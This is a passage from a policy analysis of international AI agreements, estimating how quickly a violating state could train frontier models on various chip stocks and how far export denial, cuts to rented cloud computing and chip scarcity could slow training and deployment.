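Much of this work can come before anyone has reason to suspect a breakout. A state can collect data, write software for its mix of chips and connect its data centres while it keeps to the agreement. It could also run small experiments with little risk of detection. Under the limits Scher and colleagues propose, runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can complete one in 18 days. The proposed ban on research would still forbid these experiments, but inspectors who watch large clusters would not notice them.

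Building a suitable data centre is slower and harder to hide. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. Finke therefore recommends that a state leaving an agreement give four months' notice, so that the others can respond before a newcomer catches up. But a state whose existing clusters are good enough doesn't need to build, and four months is long enough for it to finish preparing. By the formula, it could then match Grok 4 in seven weeks with 300,000 chips.

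A violator can also start from a model it already has. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, which are its parameters after training, can continue training from there. A state with the weights of a strong permitted model could skip most of the main stage and spend its computing on reinforcement learning. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum, bases its proposal on this possibility. It would set an agreement's limits according to how long a skilled team would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. That time depends on the best weights available and on the number of chips, so an agreement that leaves stronger models in circulation would have to allow fewer chips.

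The author wants a breakout time of two to three years but doubts that anyone can estimate it well. Each new model helps researchers build the next one, so the last stretch may go faster than earlier ones. An agreement designed for a one-year breakout time might leave only four months. The author therefore wants the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6, destroyed. Freely downloadable models would remain, and the author estimates that these are only six to eight months behind the leaders. These figures are the author's own judgement, in an essay the author says was written in haste.

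Developers can skip some experiments by using published methods. Western researchers have reproduced some of the results in DeepSeek's papers, according to CSIS. A company can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation). Denain and Wu report that Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with its model Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their computing on final runs because followers can copy what works. MiniMax's figures fit that expectation and Z.ai's do not, so the evidence is thin. Copying can only bring a follower to the existing frontier, so a violator that wants a stronger model has to do its own experiments from there. Companies with few chips do sometimes find methods that need less computing, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that scarcity pushes them to try risky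 ideas that larger rivals avoid.

Improvements in algorithms shorten the training run. At the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier, a secret violator with 100,000 chips that needed 145 days to train a model at Grok 4's level would need 48 days after one year and 16 days after two. Epoch AI gives a range of twofold to sixfold for the yearly gain.

Finally, a violator can add chips during a run, which Epoch AI thinks is possible with some engineering effort. This matters most for a state that starts in secret and continues openly once discovered. Suppose it trains on 100,000 hidden chips for 60 days of a 145-day run before other states find out. They seem to have 85 days to respond, but if the violator adds 900,000 declared chips, the remaining work takes less than nine days. The real figure would be higher, since connecting the new chips takes time and a million chips would work together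 less efficiently, but other states would still have far less than 85 days.

### Weeks or years

Some researchers think a breakout would take much longer than this. In early October 2026 more than two dozen of them, mostly from American and British universities, proposed a "hardwired pause" on frontier training, in which chips that can only run approved models would replace those that can train new ones. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised the plan in a newspaper article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, whose English version appeared in Mint. They write that training at a scale "significantly beyond" that of models like Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. During that time, a violator would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else.

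Their claim agrees with the formula. The difference lies mostly in the target. If Astra took 250,000 H100-equivalents four to six months, as Fithian's estimate implies, then the same work on other stocks, at the same utilisation, would take:

| H100-equivalents in the run | Match Astra | Three times Astra | Ten times Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 to 15 months | 2.5 to 4 years | 8 to 13 years |
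| 300,000 | 3 to 5 months | 10 to 15 months | 3 to 4 years |
| 1 million | 4 to 6 weeks | 3 to 4.5 months | 10 to 15 months |

The estimate of weeks applies to a violator that has about a million chips and wants to match the current frontier. The estimate of "months or years" applies to one that has fewer chips or wants to go well past the frontier. Either goal could be the relevant one. A state that had fallen behind might break an agreement just to catch up, but a state that feared only a rival getting a much stronger model would care about how long it takes to go well past the frontier.

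Eichengreen and colleagues also have a different stock in mind, mainly one held by a secret violator. With a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, even matching Astra takes most of a year or more. Their argument is weaker against an open violator, which doesn't have to conceal what it is doing. Fithian concedes in the Nautilus interview that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one, though he thinks others could slow the superpower down a lot.

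Fithian also says in the interview that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI. The two were probably about level at the end of 2025, when China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI had 1.74 million. OpenAI's stock has been growing much faster, so the statement was probably true by October. But having less hardware than OpenAI is weak evidence that China could not train a model like Astra, because OpenAI needed only a fraction of its own chips to train it.

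The starting point is the hardest difference to settle. Eichengreen and colleagues measure progress by the scale of training, and a run ten times the size of Astra's would take a long time. If *AI breakout time* is right, a state that held Astra's weights could reach a dangerous model with much less computing. Nobody has tested how far additional reinforcement learning would take a model that strong, so the table may greatly overstate the time such a violator would need.

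These training times would shrink during a long agreement as training becomes more efficient. Eichengreen and colleagues say the pause they describe could last a decade or more, depending partly on the pace of those gains. If restrictions on research held efficiency gains to 25 per cent a year, far below the recent rate, the same chips would train a given model about nine times faster after ten years, and a run that now takes 290 days would take 31.

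## How long export denial takes to reduce computing power

A state that openly broke the agreement with a million chips could match Grok 4 in about two weeks of training, or Astra in four to six weeks. In that time, other governments would have to agree that a violation had occurred, order their companies to stop selling, persuade other supplier countries to do the same, and deal with goods already in transit. Even if they did all this on the first day, the violator would keep the chips it already had, and a training run of a few weeks depends very little on new ones.

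### Agreeing on the violation and issuing the order

No government has yet had to decide whether another broke an AI agreement, so nobody has measured how long such a decision takes. According to Finke, violations might lead to sanctions or go to the UN Security Council, as under other treaties. The Council is unlikely to act quickly against the United States or China, because each can veto its resolutions. Finke also mentions that North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that the UN still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. An open violator might likewise insist that it had left the AI agreement lawfully and so had not broken it.

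Past US chip controls give a rough idea of how long one government takes to act when it sees no emergency. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was training AI systems on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre (Tan, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, 2026). The US government restricted such rentals a year later, and it had taken about as long to restrict Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. Governments facing a breakout would presumably act faster, but a state violating the agreement in secret would deny it, and some governments would want more proof.

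Disagreement within a government can add to the delay. When the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), announced the rule on rentals, it described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The American law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this wording as a sign that the agencies were split over whether to issue the rule at all.

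Issuing an order is the fastest step in export denial. The rule on rentals came into force three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier rules gave companies more time. In October 2023, BIS allowed 30 days before new limits on chipmaking equipment took effect. Its December 2024 rules applied at once, but companies had until the end of the month to comply with some of them, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). BIS can also avoid drafting a general rule by writing to individual companies to tell them they now need a licence.

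A violator may be able to get the export denial reversed. In September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by restricted Chinese companies. China responded with broad limits on its exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. Tan notes that China controls 93 per cent of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the American defence industry depends. The US extension lasted six weeks. Washington then suspended it for a year in exchange for China suspending its limits, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). A coalition that gave way as quickly during a breakout might lift its export denial before the training run had finished.

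### Bringing in the other suppliers

No single country supplies everything needed to make an AI chip. American companies design most of the leading chips, factories in Taiwan make them, and the machines in those factories come mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. A violator that loses one supplier will look for another.

The controls on chipmaking machines are the best evidence of how long suppliers take to act together. The United States restricted these machines in October 2022. A year later it revised its list, apparently to match recent Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). So three friendly governments took about a year to reach similar rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that US policy changes since then have made planning harder for the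 Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, and that evasion tends to happen in the gaps between national rules.

The United States can do more by itself to block exports of finished chips. It claims authority over foreign-made AI chips that depend on American technology, wherever they are going, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule keeps this claim. If the United States were the violator, the decision to deny exports would lie mostly with Taiwan, along with the countries that supply memory and machines. Taiwan would have to cut off its most important military partner, so a quick decision is hard to imagine.

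### Goods already shipped or in storage

Deliveries may continue for some time after an order to stop exports. Under the November rule, shipments already on their way could proceed if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale. A coalition responding to a breakout could refuse such a grace period and turn ships around, but it could do nothing about chips that had already cleared customs.

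A violator can also switch on chips it has received but never installed. If China holds 2.4 million H100-equivalents and four-fifths of them are running, about 480,000 are idle. Switching them all on would increase its working stock by a quarter, even after deliveries had stopped. Some of the idle chips are probably broken, and others may have no data centre to go into. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, so chips that need a new building would come too late for a short training run. Chips that fit into existing halls could start within weeks.

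The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would add to China's computing power if Beijing let them in, and Chinese factories would keep producing chips. CNAS forecasts that they will make about 390,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or more than 30,000 a month. Export denial would slow those factories only after they had used up their stockpiles of foreign parts.

### What denial takes away from a run

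If all these delays disappeared, and denial stopped every source of new chips on the day the run began, the computing power the violator lost would depend on how fast its stock would otherwise have grown.

Let g be the growth rate and T the length of the run. A stock that supplies one unit of computing per year at the start supplies T units over the run if it stays the same size. If it grows steadily, it supplies (e^(gT) − 1)/g units, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The share of the computing that denial removes is therefore

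1 − gT/(e^(gT) − 1).

If the stock would have doubled every six months, g is about 1.39 per year, and a three-month run loses 16 per cent. That assumes fast growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which makes g about 1.10. China's stock has been growing more slowly. On the estimates given earlier, it grows 45 per cent in 2026 if smuggling continues, from about 2 million H100-equivalents to 2.9 million. The table applies the formula to all three rates, but nobody has observed these losses in a real case.

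| Length of run | Stock doubles every six months | Stock triples every year (world, 2025) | Stock grows 45% a year (China, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| 3 months | 16% | 13% | 5% |
| 6 months | 31% | 25% | 9% |
| 12 months | 54% | 45% | 17% |
| 24 months | 82% | 73% | 33% |

Growth may be slowing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate, a three-month run would lose 11 per cent.

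The losses are shares of the computing power the violator would have had if its chip stock had kept growing. Denial does not make a run slower than it would be on the chips already in place. For example, a run that matches Grok 4 with 100,000 chips needs 145 days on the held stock. If the stock had tripled each year and the violator had added every new chip to the run, it would have finished in about 120 days, so denial delays it by about 25 days. Denial delays a 29-day run by about one day. A violator that planned to use only the chips it already held would stay on schedule in both cases.

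The China column still overstates the effect of export denial, because it is calculated as if denial also stopped Chinese factories and smugglers. These two sources account for nearly all of the growth. Smuggling is already illegal, so a new ban would reduce it only if enforcement improved. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) describes BIS as chronically understaffed and says it mostly investigates violations after they happen. The legal imports that a ban could certainly stop came to perhaps 50,000 H200s in 2026. Losing a supply of that size would reduce China's computing power by about 0.3 per cent over three months.

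By this formula, the United States would lose more than China. American companies buy AI chips freely and own most of the world's supply, so their stock probably grows at about the world rate. At that rate, complete denial would reduce the computing available to a year-long American run by 45 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a Chinese one. But much of the American stock would otherwise be idle or doing other work, and a government that took it over would be unlikely to need a full year for the run.

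Delay reduces all these figures. If denial begins a time L after the start of the run, the lost share becomes

e^(gL) × [e^(g(T − L)) − 1 − g(T − L)] ÷ (e^(gT) − 1).

With a six-month doubling, a lag of one month cuts the loss from a three-month run from 16 to 8 per cent, and a lag of two months cuts it to 2 per cent. The loss falls this fast because the last chips to arrive would make up most of the growth but have the least time to work. A lag matters less in a longer run. A one-year run would lose 37 per cent with a three-month lag, compared with 54 per cent with none.

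In an example that includes the earlier steps, an open violator begins training on 300,000 chips and needs 48 days to match Grok 4. Other states take a week to agree on a response and three days to issue their orders, and they let goods in transit arrive for another 30 days, so the last chips arrive on day 40. Even if the violator's stock had been tripling every year, export denial would remove about 0.2 per cent of the computing for that run. A week is a very optimistic guess for reaching agreement, and the example leaves out chips in storage.

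### Which forms of denial work fastest

Other states can withhold more than chips. The table shows how soon each form of denial could affect a training run. Except for the 90 days in the US rule, the times are judgements based on where each good enters the supply chain.

| What other states withhold | What the violator can still use | Time before a run is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Computing rented abroad | Chips at home | Hours or days once the operator acts; up to 90 days under the US rule |
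| Finished chips | Chips installed, in transit or in storage | Weeks to months, through slower growth |
| Spares and servicing | Working machines, and parts from idle ones | Months |
| High-bandwidth memory | Finished chips, and memory in stock | Months, once stocks run out |
| Software support | Software already installed | Months or longer |
| Chipmaking tools | Machines already in its factories | A year or more |

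Denying memory is probably the quickest way to reduce a Chinese factory's output, since the supply of memory already seems to limit how many chips Huawei can make. But a chip that the factory fails to finish this month would have joined the run weeks later at the earliest. Denying new chipmaking tools would take even longer to have an effect, because a factory has to install and tune a machine before using it to make chips. Refusing to service the machines a factory already has would probably slow it sooner than denying it new ones.

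Losing software support would have a limited effect on a violator. Nvidia does not support smuggled chips, yet Chinese companies have kept buying them in large numbers, so they evidently manage without its help. A violator would miss later updates and might struggle to fix an unfamiliar fault, but its existing software would keep working unless the supplier had designed it to need regular permission from abroad.

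A violator that cannot buy replacements will slowly lose chips as they wear out. At an assumed failure rate of a tenth per year, about 26,000 of a million chips would fail during a three-month run. Because the failures would be spread over the run, it would lose only about 1.3 per cent of its computing. At three times that failure rate, the loss would be between 4 and 5 per cent. An open violator could also replace the failed chips with others from its civilian data centres.

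### Cutting off rented computing

Rented computing is the exception, because the violator never has the chips. When a foreign operator closes the account, the violator's computing power falls immediately instead of just failing to grow.

Chinese companies rent a good deal of computing power, though estimates vary widely. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. King reached the upper figure by starting with the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and subtracting sales to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out, and chips that American AI laboratories use. The remainder is the most Chinese companies could conceivably rent, so it is weak evidence of how much they do rent. The lower figure is based on rentals reported by journalists and others, and King thinks the truth is probably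 near it. ChinaTalk's estimate is somewhat higher, at about a million.

Known contracts account for only part of this. Tan reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that many Chinese customers in South-East Asia have reserved computing for five to seven years. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one campus in Johor, Malaysia, holds the equivalent of 584,000 H100s. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips, and the owners may not be the ones using them.

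If Chinese companies rent 670,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents and China has about 2 million at home, ending all the rentals would remove a quarter to a third of the combined total. By the formula, stopping all growth in China's own stock would take two years to remove as much.

The effect of cutting off rented foreign chips on a forbidden training run is harder to judge. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, so rented chips are good enough for training. But a government planning a breakout would have reasons to keep the run at home. A foreign operator could end it at any moment. Cloud companies also have the technical means to monitor what their customers run, although they generally say they don't, and US law allows intelligence agencies to collect information on foreigners from American providers.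 A violator would do better to move ordinary work, such as answering customers' questions, abroad and free its domestic chips for training. Cutting off the rented chips would then force it to choose between the run and those services, and a state determined to finish the run would let the services suffer for a few weeks.

A violator that did train abroad could continue training on its own chips after a cut-off if it had sent home the latest saved copy of the model.

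### What US law now allows

Until November 2026, American law did not restrict most of these rentals. BIS had told companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent no goods, software or technology to the customer. Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Chips already installed abroad can also fall under the rule if the operator starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

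The American threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US government measure of chip speed. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is tiny by commercial standards, since that many chips at 40 per cent utilisation would need more than 50 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. But they could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose in about 38 days, so a tenant could stay under the American threshold and still break a strict AI agreement.

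The rule counts data centres that share resources as a single system, but a larger tenant could divide its work among unconnected operators, renting from each through a different shell company. Tan warns that renters can hide their ownership and spread training over several clusters to conceal its size. The rule puts the burden of checking on suppliers. WilmerHale explains that if a data centre refuses to say enough about its customers, the exporter must presume that it would be breaking the rule.

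Data centres that already served covered Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". An operator that already has its chips and a seven-year contract could therefore keep its tenant and accept the loss of later deliveries. Its own government could order it to stop, but host countries would lose revenue, and Tan expects them to object. The 90-day period is also far too long for responding to a breakout, because a violator with 300,000 chips could match Grok 4 in about half that time. In an emergency BIS could send letters to the largest operators, though an operator outside the United States might still wait to see what its own government wanted.

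The rule might not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether existing law covers everything in the rule, and Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported that would give the agency explicit power over remote access. The rule also appears to leave a gap in the United States. It controls exports, and Tan points out that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company then rents them to Chinese customers.

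The rule also restricts shipments of the chips to the countries where Chinese companies rent them. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exception.

Before the rule, Tan argued for some restraint. Cutting off rented computing could quickly reduce China's AI capacity if its AI development became more threatening, but the United States could do it only once. If BIS now refuses most licences, Chinese companies will lose their rented chips during 2027 whether or not anyone has broken an agreement. They would then have time to replace them, and a later coalition would have little left to cut off. If BIS grants most licences, the chips could still be cut off later,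 and Washington will at least know from the licences where many of them are.

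## What denial can do against deployment of the finished model

A violator can start running the finished model the day training ends, using the same chips. Export denial cannot prevent this, but it can limit how many copies the violator runs at once by keeping it from buying more chips. How much that limit matters depends on what the violator wants the model for.

A formula much like the one for training gives the number of copies. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. So

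copies = (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy).

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process a given token. Developers divide many recent models into parts called experts and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has an estimated 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 49 billion for each token, according to The Tech Portal's *China’s DeepSeek permanently cuts prices of flagship V4-Pro AI model by 75%* (2026).

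Suppose a violator has 500,000 H100-equivalents running at 10 per cent utilisation, and its model has 200 billion active parameters. The chips perform 5 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second and each token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP, so they produce 125 million tokens per second. That is enough for 2.5 million copies writing 50 tokens per second each. A copy here means one stream of work, and a group of chips can handle many streams with a single set of weights.

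| Change to the example | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 million |
| 100,000 chips (a secret violator) | 500,000 |
| 5% utilisation | 1.25 million |
| 30% utilisation | 7.5 million |
| 49 billion active parameters | 10 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 500,000 |
| 20 tokens per second | 6.25 million |

The range for utilisation comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which also tries to convert tokens into human labour. A person thinking for eight hours uses the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens. But on a set of software tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what takes a person a working day. By those measures, the 2.5 million copies would do the work of 1.4 million to 45 million people, but only on tasks the model can do.

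### Why memory often sets the limit

The formula counts arithmetic, but chips that run a model spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Ma and Patterson (2026) describe two phases of inference in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. The chips first read the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. They then write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they must fetch the model's weights from memory again but do little arithmetic with them.

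Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. But each user also has a separate store of intermediate results (the key-value cache), which the chips must re-read for every new token. This cache grows with the length of the text and can become as large as the weights, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). A chip's maximum speed is then its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs per byte read, even if its arithmetic units could run faster.

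Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how prompt length affects the output of 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens. Part of that fortyfold drop comes from the extra arithmetic needed to process the longer prompts. Long prompts are typical of agents, models that work through a task in many steps and keep a record of what they have done.

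Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a direct test, which replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. According to Nvidia, one of its GB300 chips served 57.5 agents and one H200 served 1.4 when running DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second. At 10 per cent utilisation, the formula predicts about 85 for the newer GB300, which is fairly close, and 34 for the older H200, which is about 24 times too high. Nvidia has an interest in making its newer chips look good, and Artificial Analysis says the H200 may have more room for improvement because Nvidia did not tune that system.

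Even so, the type of chip matters a lot. The violator's 500,000 H100-equivalents would serve about 700,000 of these agents if they were all H200s, and more than 11 million if they were all GB300s. China has some Blackwell chips, but most of its stock is older or Chinese-made, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

An estimate of China's chip stock based on arithmetic speed could greatly understate what it can deploy, because it undercounts the H20. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the H20 is 20 per cent faster than the H100 for inference, thanks to its memory. By arithmetic speed, the 1.5 million H20s that China bought equal only about 220,000 H100s, but for running models they might be worth up to 1.8 million. IFP therefore suggested adding memory bandwidth to the limits in US export controls.

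### How many copies each use needs

Some of the most dangerous uses need very few chips. McFaul and Bresnick, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, studied thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the Chinese military. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, their paper, describes a laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s to support research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Another unit wanted a cyber training system that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". These are requests, so they do not show what the military received or how well it worked.

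By the formula, sixteen H100s would run about 80 copies of the model in the example, and Scher and colleagues would leave a set that small unmonitored. The minimum number of chips needed to run a model depends in practice on memory. At four bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, or the memory of about seven H100s. No plausible form of export denial would leave a state with fewer than seven chips.

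McFaul and Bresnick nevertheless argue that limits on computing hold back the Chinese military, because it uses models from commercial laboratories and the limits slow those laboratories down. That is a reasonable argument for controls before a model exists, but it doesn't apply once a breakout has succeeded.

| Use | Copies needed (rough assumption) | H100-equivalents by the formula |
|---|---|---|
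| Cyber attack or weapons research by a small team | 10 to 1,000 | Up to 200, with a minimum set by memory |
| Automated AI research | 10,000 to several million | 2,000 to about a million |
| Assistants for 100 million office workers | 23 million | 4.6 million |

On older chips and long tasks, the numbers in the last column could be ten or more times higher.

Automated research, in which copies of the model do the work of AI researchers, could use almost any number of chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from the same group as the AI 2040 scenario, predicted that a leading company might run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which would take roughly five times the output in the example. But a violator could do a lot with less. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers, so even a tenth of the 2.5 million copies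 would outnumber them 25 to one. Denial would limit this workforce but not prevent it. It is also unclear how much the last million copies would add, since a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that research is hard to divide among so many workers.

The last row assumes that each worker uses about a million output tokens a day, which is Epoch AI's rough estimate for Meta employees. Serving 100 million people at that rate would take nearly twice the 2.4 million H100-equivalents that China may hold at the end of 2026. A large military that used the model throughout its ranks might also need a great many chips, though nobody has published an estimate. The Chinese documents include a request for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles and another for a system to translate, write documents and analyze images. One such system needs few chips, but if thousands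 of military units used these systems all day, they would compete with civilian services for the same chips.

A violator's advantage also depends on how many agents its rivals can run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents worldwide. If most of those chips belong to states that kept the agreement, the violator would have a stronger model than its rivals but could run far fewer copies. It is hard to say which side would be better off.

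### What happened when Chinese companies ran short

Existing export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so Chinese AI companies provide some evidence of how denial affects deployment. Soon after releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, the Beijing company Moonshot AI publicly admitted that the service was very slow. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese laboratories that summer, and cites a report that DeepSeek delayed a model to avoid similar problems. In November 2025, Alibaba's chief executive said the company could not install servers fast enough. Alibaba gave lower priority to customers who only rented chips for simple inference, according to ServerNews' *Сословное право доступа*.

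The shortages continued in 2026. *China's DeepSeek makes permanent 75% cut in V4-Pro AI model prices* (Sultan and Baptista, 2026) reports that DeepSeek launched V4 Pro in April at up to 12 times the price of its smaller Flash model and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". DeepSeek then cut the price by three-quarters, but in August it raised prices again and began to charge more at busy times, according to *DeepSeek launches V4 Pro at prices up to 14 times higher* (The Indian Express). The August version was also a better model, so the increase alone is weak evidence of a chip shortage. Charging more at busy times is stronger evidence that capacity was tight.

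In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that denying Chinese companies high-end hardware "degrades their ability to directly serve AI to global publics" (*Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints*, The Korea Times, 2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought the main reason for the pause was more likely that Moonshot had not expected so many users (*China’s new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity*, The Zimbabwe Mail).

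American companies can buy all the chips that suppliers will sell them, but they run short too. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports that large US cloud companies say a lack of computing power keeps them from meeting demand. So a shortage at a Chinese company doesn't prove that export controls caused it, though the controls have surely made it worse.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Tencent. The day before the US rule on rented chips took effect, one of its executives told analysts that the company's newer models could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, and that he expected no substantial harm to cloud revenue. Tencent's president said the rule would probably slow the training of its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. An education company's founder said in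 The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that businesses that build products on existing models had hardly noticed the restrictions.

The scale of Tencent's service supports its executives' claims, though they had an obvious reason to reassure investors. Its agent, WorkBuddy, has more than 10 million daily users who consume over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). That is about nine times as many tokens as the chips in the example could generate. The comparison overstates Tencent's computing capacity, because its total probably includes input tokens, which take less computing time than generated ones, and WorkBuddy may use much smaller models. Still, WorkBuddy's usage shows that scarce chips have not kept a Chinese company from serving millions of people.

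Chinese-made chips may also improve. Huawei reportedly aimed to ship about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Allen told Congress in 2025 that poor software left many Ascend chips underused, and denied that DeepSeek had shown that serving strong models takes few advanced chips. If Tencent's account is right, the software problem has eased, at least for inference.

Better methods also help the violator. Epoch AI reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that drop presumably came from newer chips, which the violator could not buy under denial. But if better software alone cut the computing needed per task threefold each year, the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in the table would fall to about 500,000 after two years.

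A violator could also have the model served abroad. Tencent is looking for foreign companies to run models for WorkBuddy's users outside China, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*. But a violator would have to send the forbidden model's weights to an operator that might copy them. Other governments could also shut that operator down, as they could any rented computing. Publishing the weights would be harder to stop. Mint notes that Chinese companies short of chips have released their models openly and let others serve them. Publishing would give away the advantage the violator broke the agreement to get, so it would probably publish only if it wanted the model to spread.

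### Serving the model or training the next one

Chips that are serving the model cannot train its successor. If a violator uses a share s of its chips for serving, the next training run takes 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as long. A million H100-equivalents, all used for training, would finish a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 145 days. If 44 per cent of them were serving users, Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's share for inference in 2025, the run would take about 260 days. If two-thirds were, IFP's upper figure for inference in 2026, it would take about 435 days.

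Tencent has had to choose between using scarce chips itself and renting them to customers. In 2025 it kept them for its own use, which held back its cloud business. A year later it moved more computing to serving models and renting out chips, and cloud growth picked up, according to Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. A company with a growing supply of chips can assign the new ones to customers and leave the old ones in training, but a violator under export denial can add chips to one job only by taking them from another.

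The same is true of automated research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that copies of an AI researcher use chips that could be running experiments, so they are worth running only if their ideas are better than the human staff's. A mixed stock of chips makes the choice easier, because the state can serve the model on its H20s while it trains the next one on better chips.

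### Which harms a limit on copies would prevent

The value of constraining deployment depends on why the states signed the agreement. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, even the first copies are dangerous, so a cap of a few million would do little to reduce the danger. Fewer copies might give others more time to react, but there is no evidence on how much. A cap would also do little for an agreement meant to prevent new biological weapons or attacks on power grids, because a small team with a few dozen chips could do the damage.

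Denial helps more if the signatories mainly feared that one state would use advanced AI to dominate the others economically or militarily. Dominance would probably take tens of millions of copies of the model, and a violator with a fixed stock of chips could not run that many soon. But the violator would choose who gets the copies it can run, and a government that had just broken an AI agreement would probably put its military, security services and AI researchers before office workers and foreign customers.

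## What denial can do against follow-on training runs

A state that has trained one forbidden model will probably want a stronger one. Export denial has the best chance of working against this follow-on run, because the run needs more computing power than the first and starts later, after denial has had time to take effect.

Companies have increased the FLOP in frontier training runs about fivefold a year. Suppose a violator can put 500,000 H100-equivalents into a run and cannot get any more. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the lowest estimate for Astra, would take 58 days. If the frontier kept growing at that rate, the violator would soon fall far behind.

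| Years after the cut-off | Size of a frontier run | Time on 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
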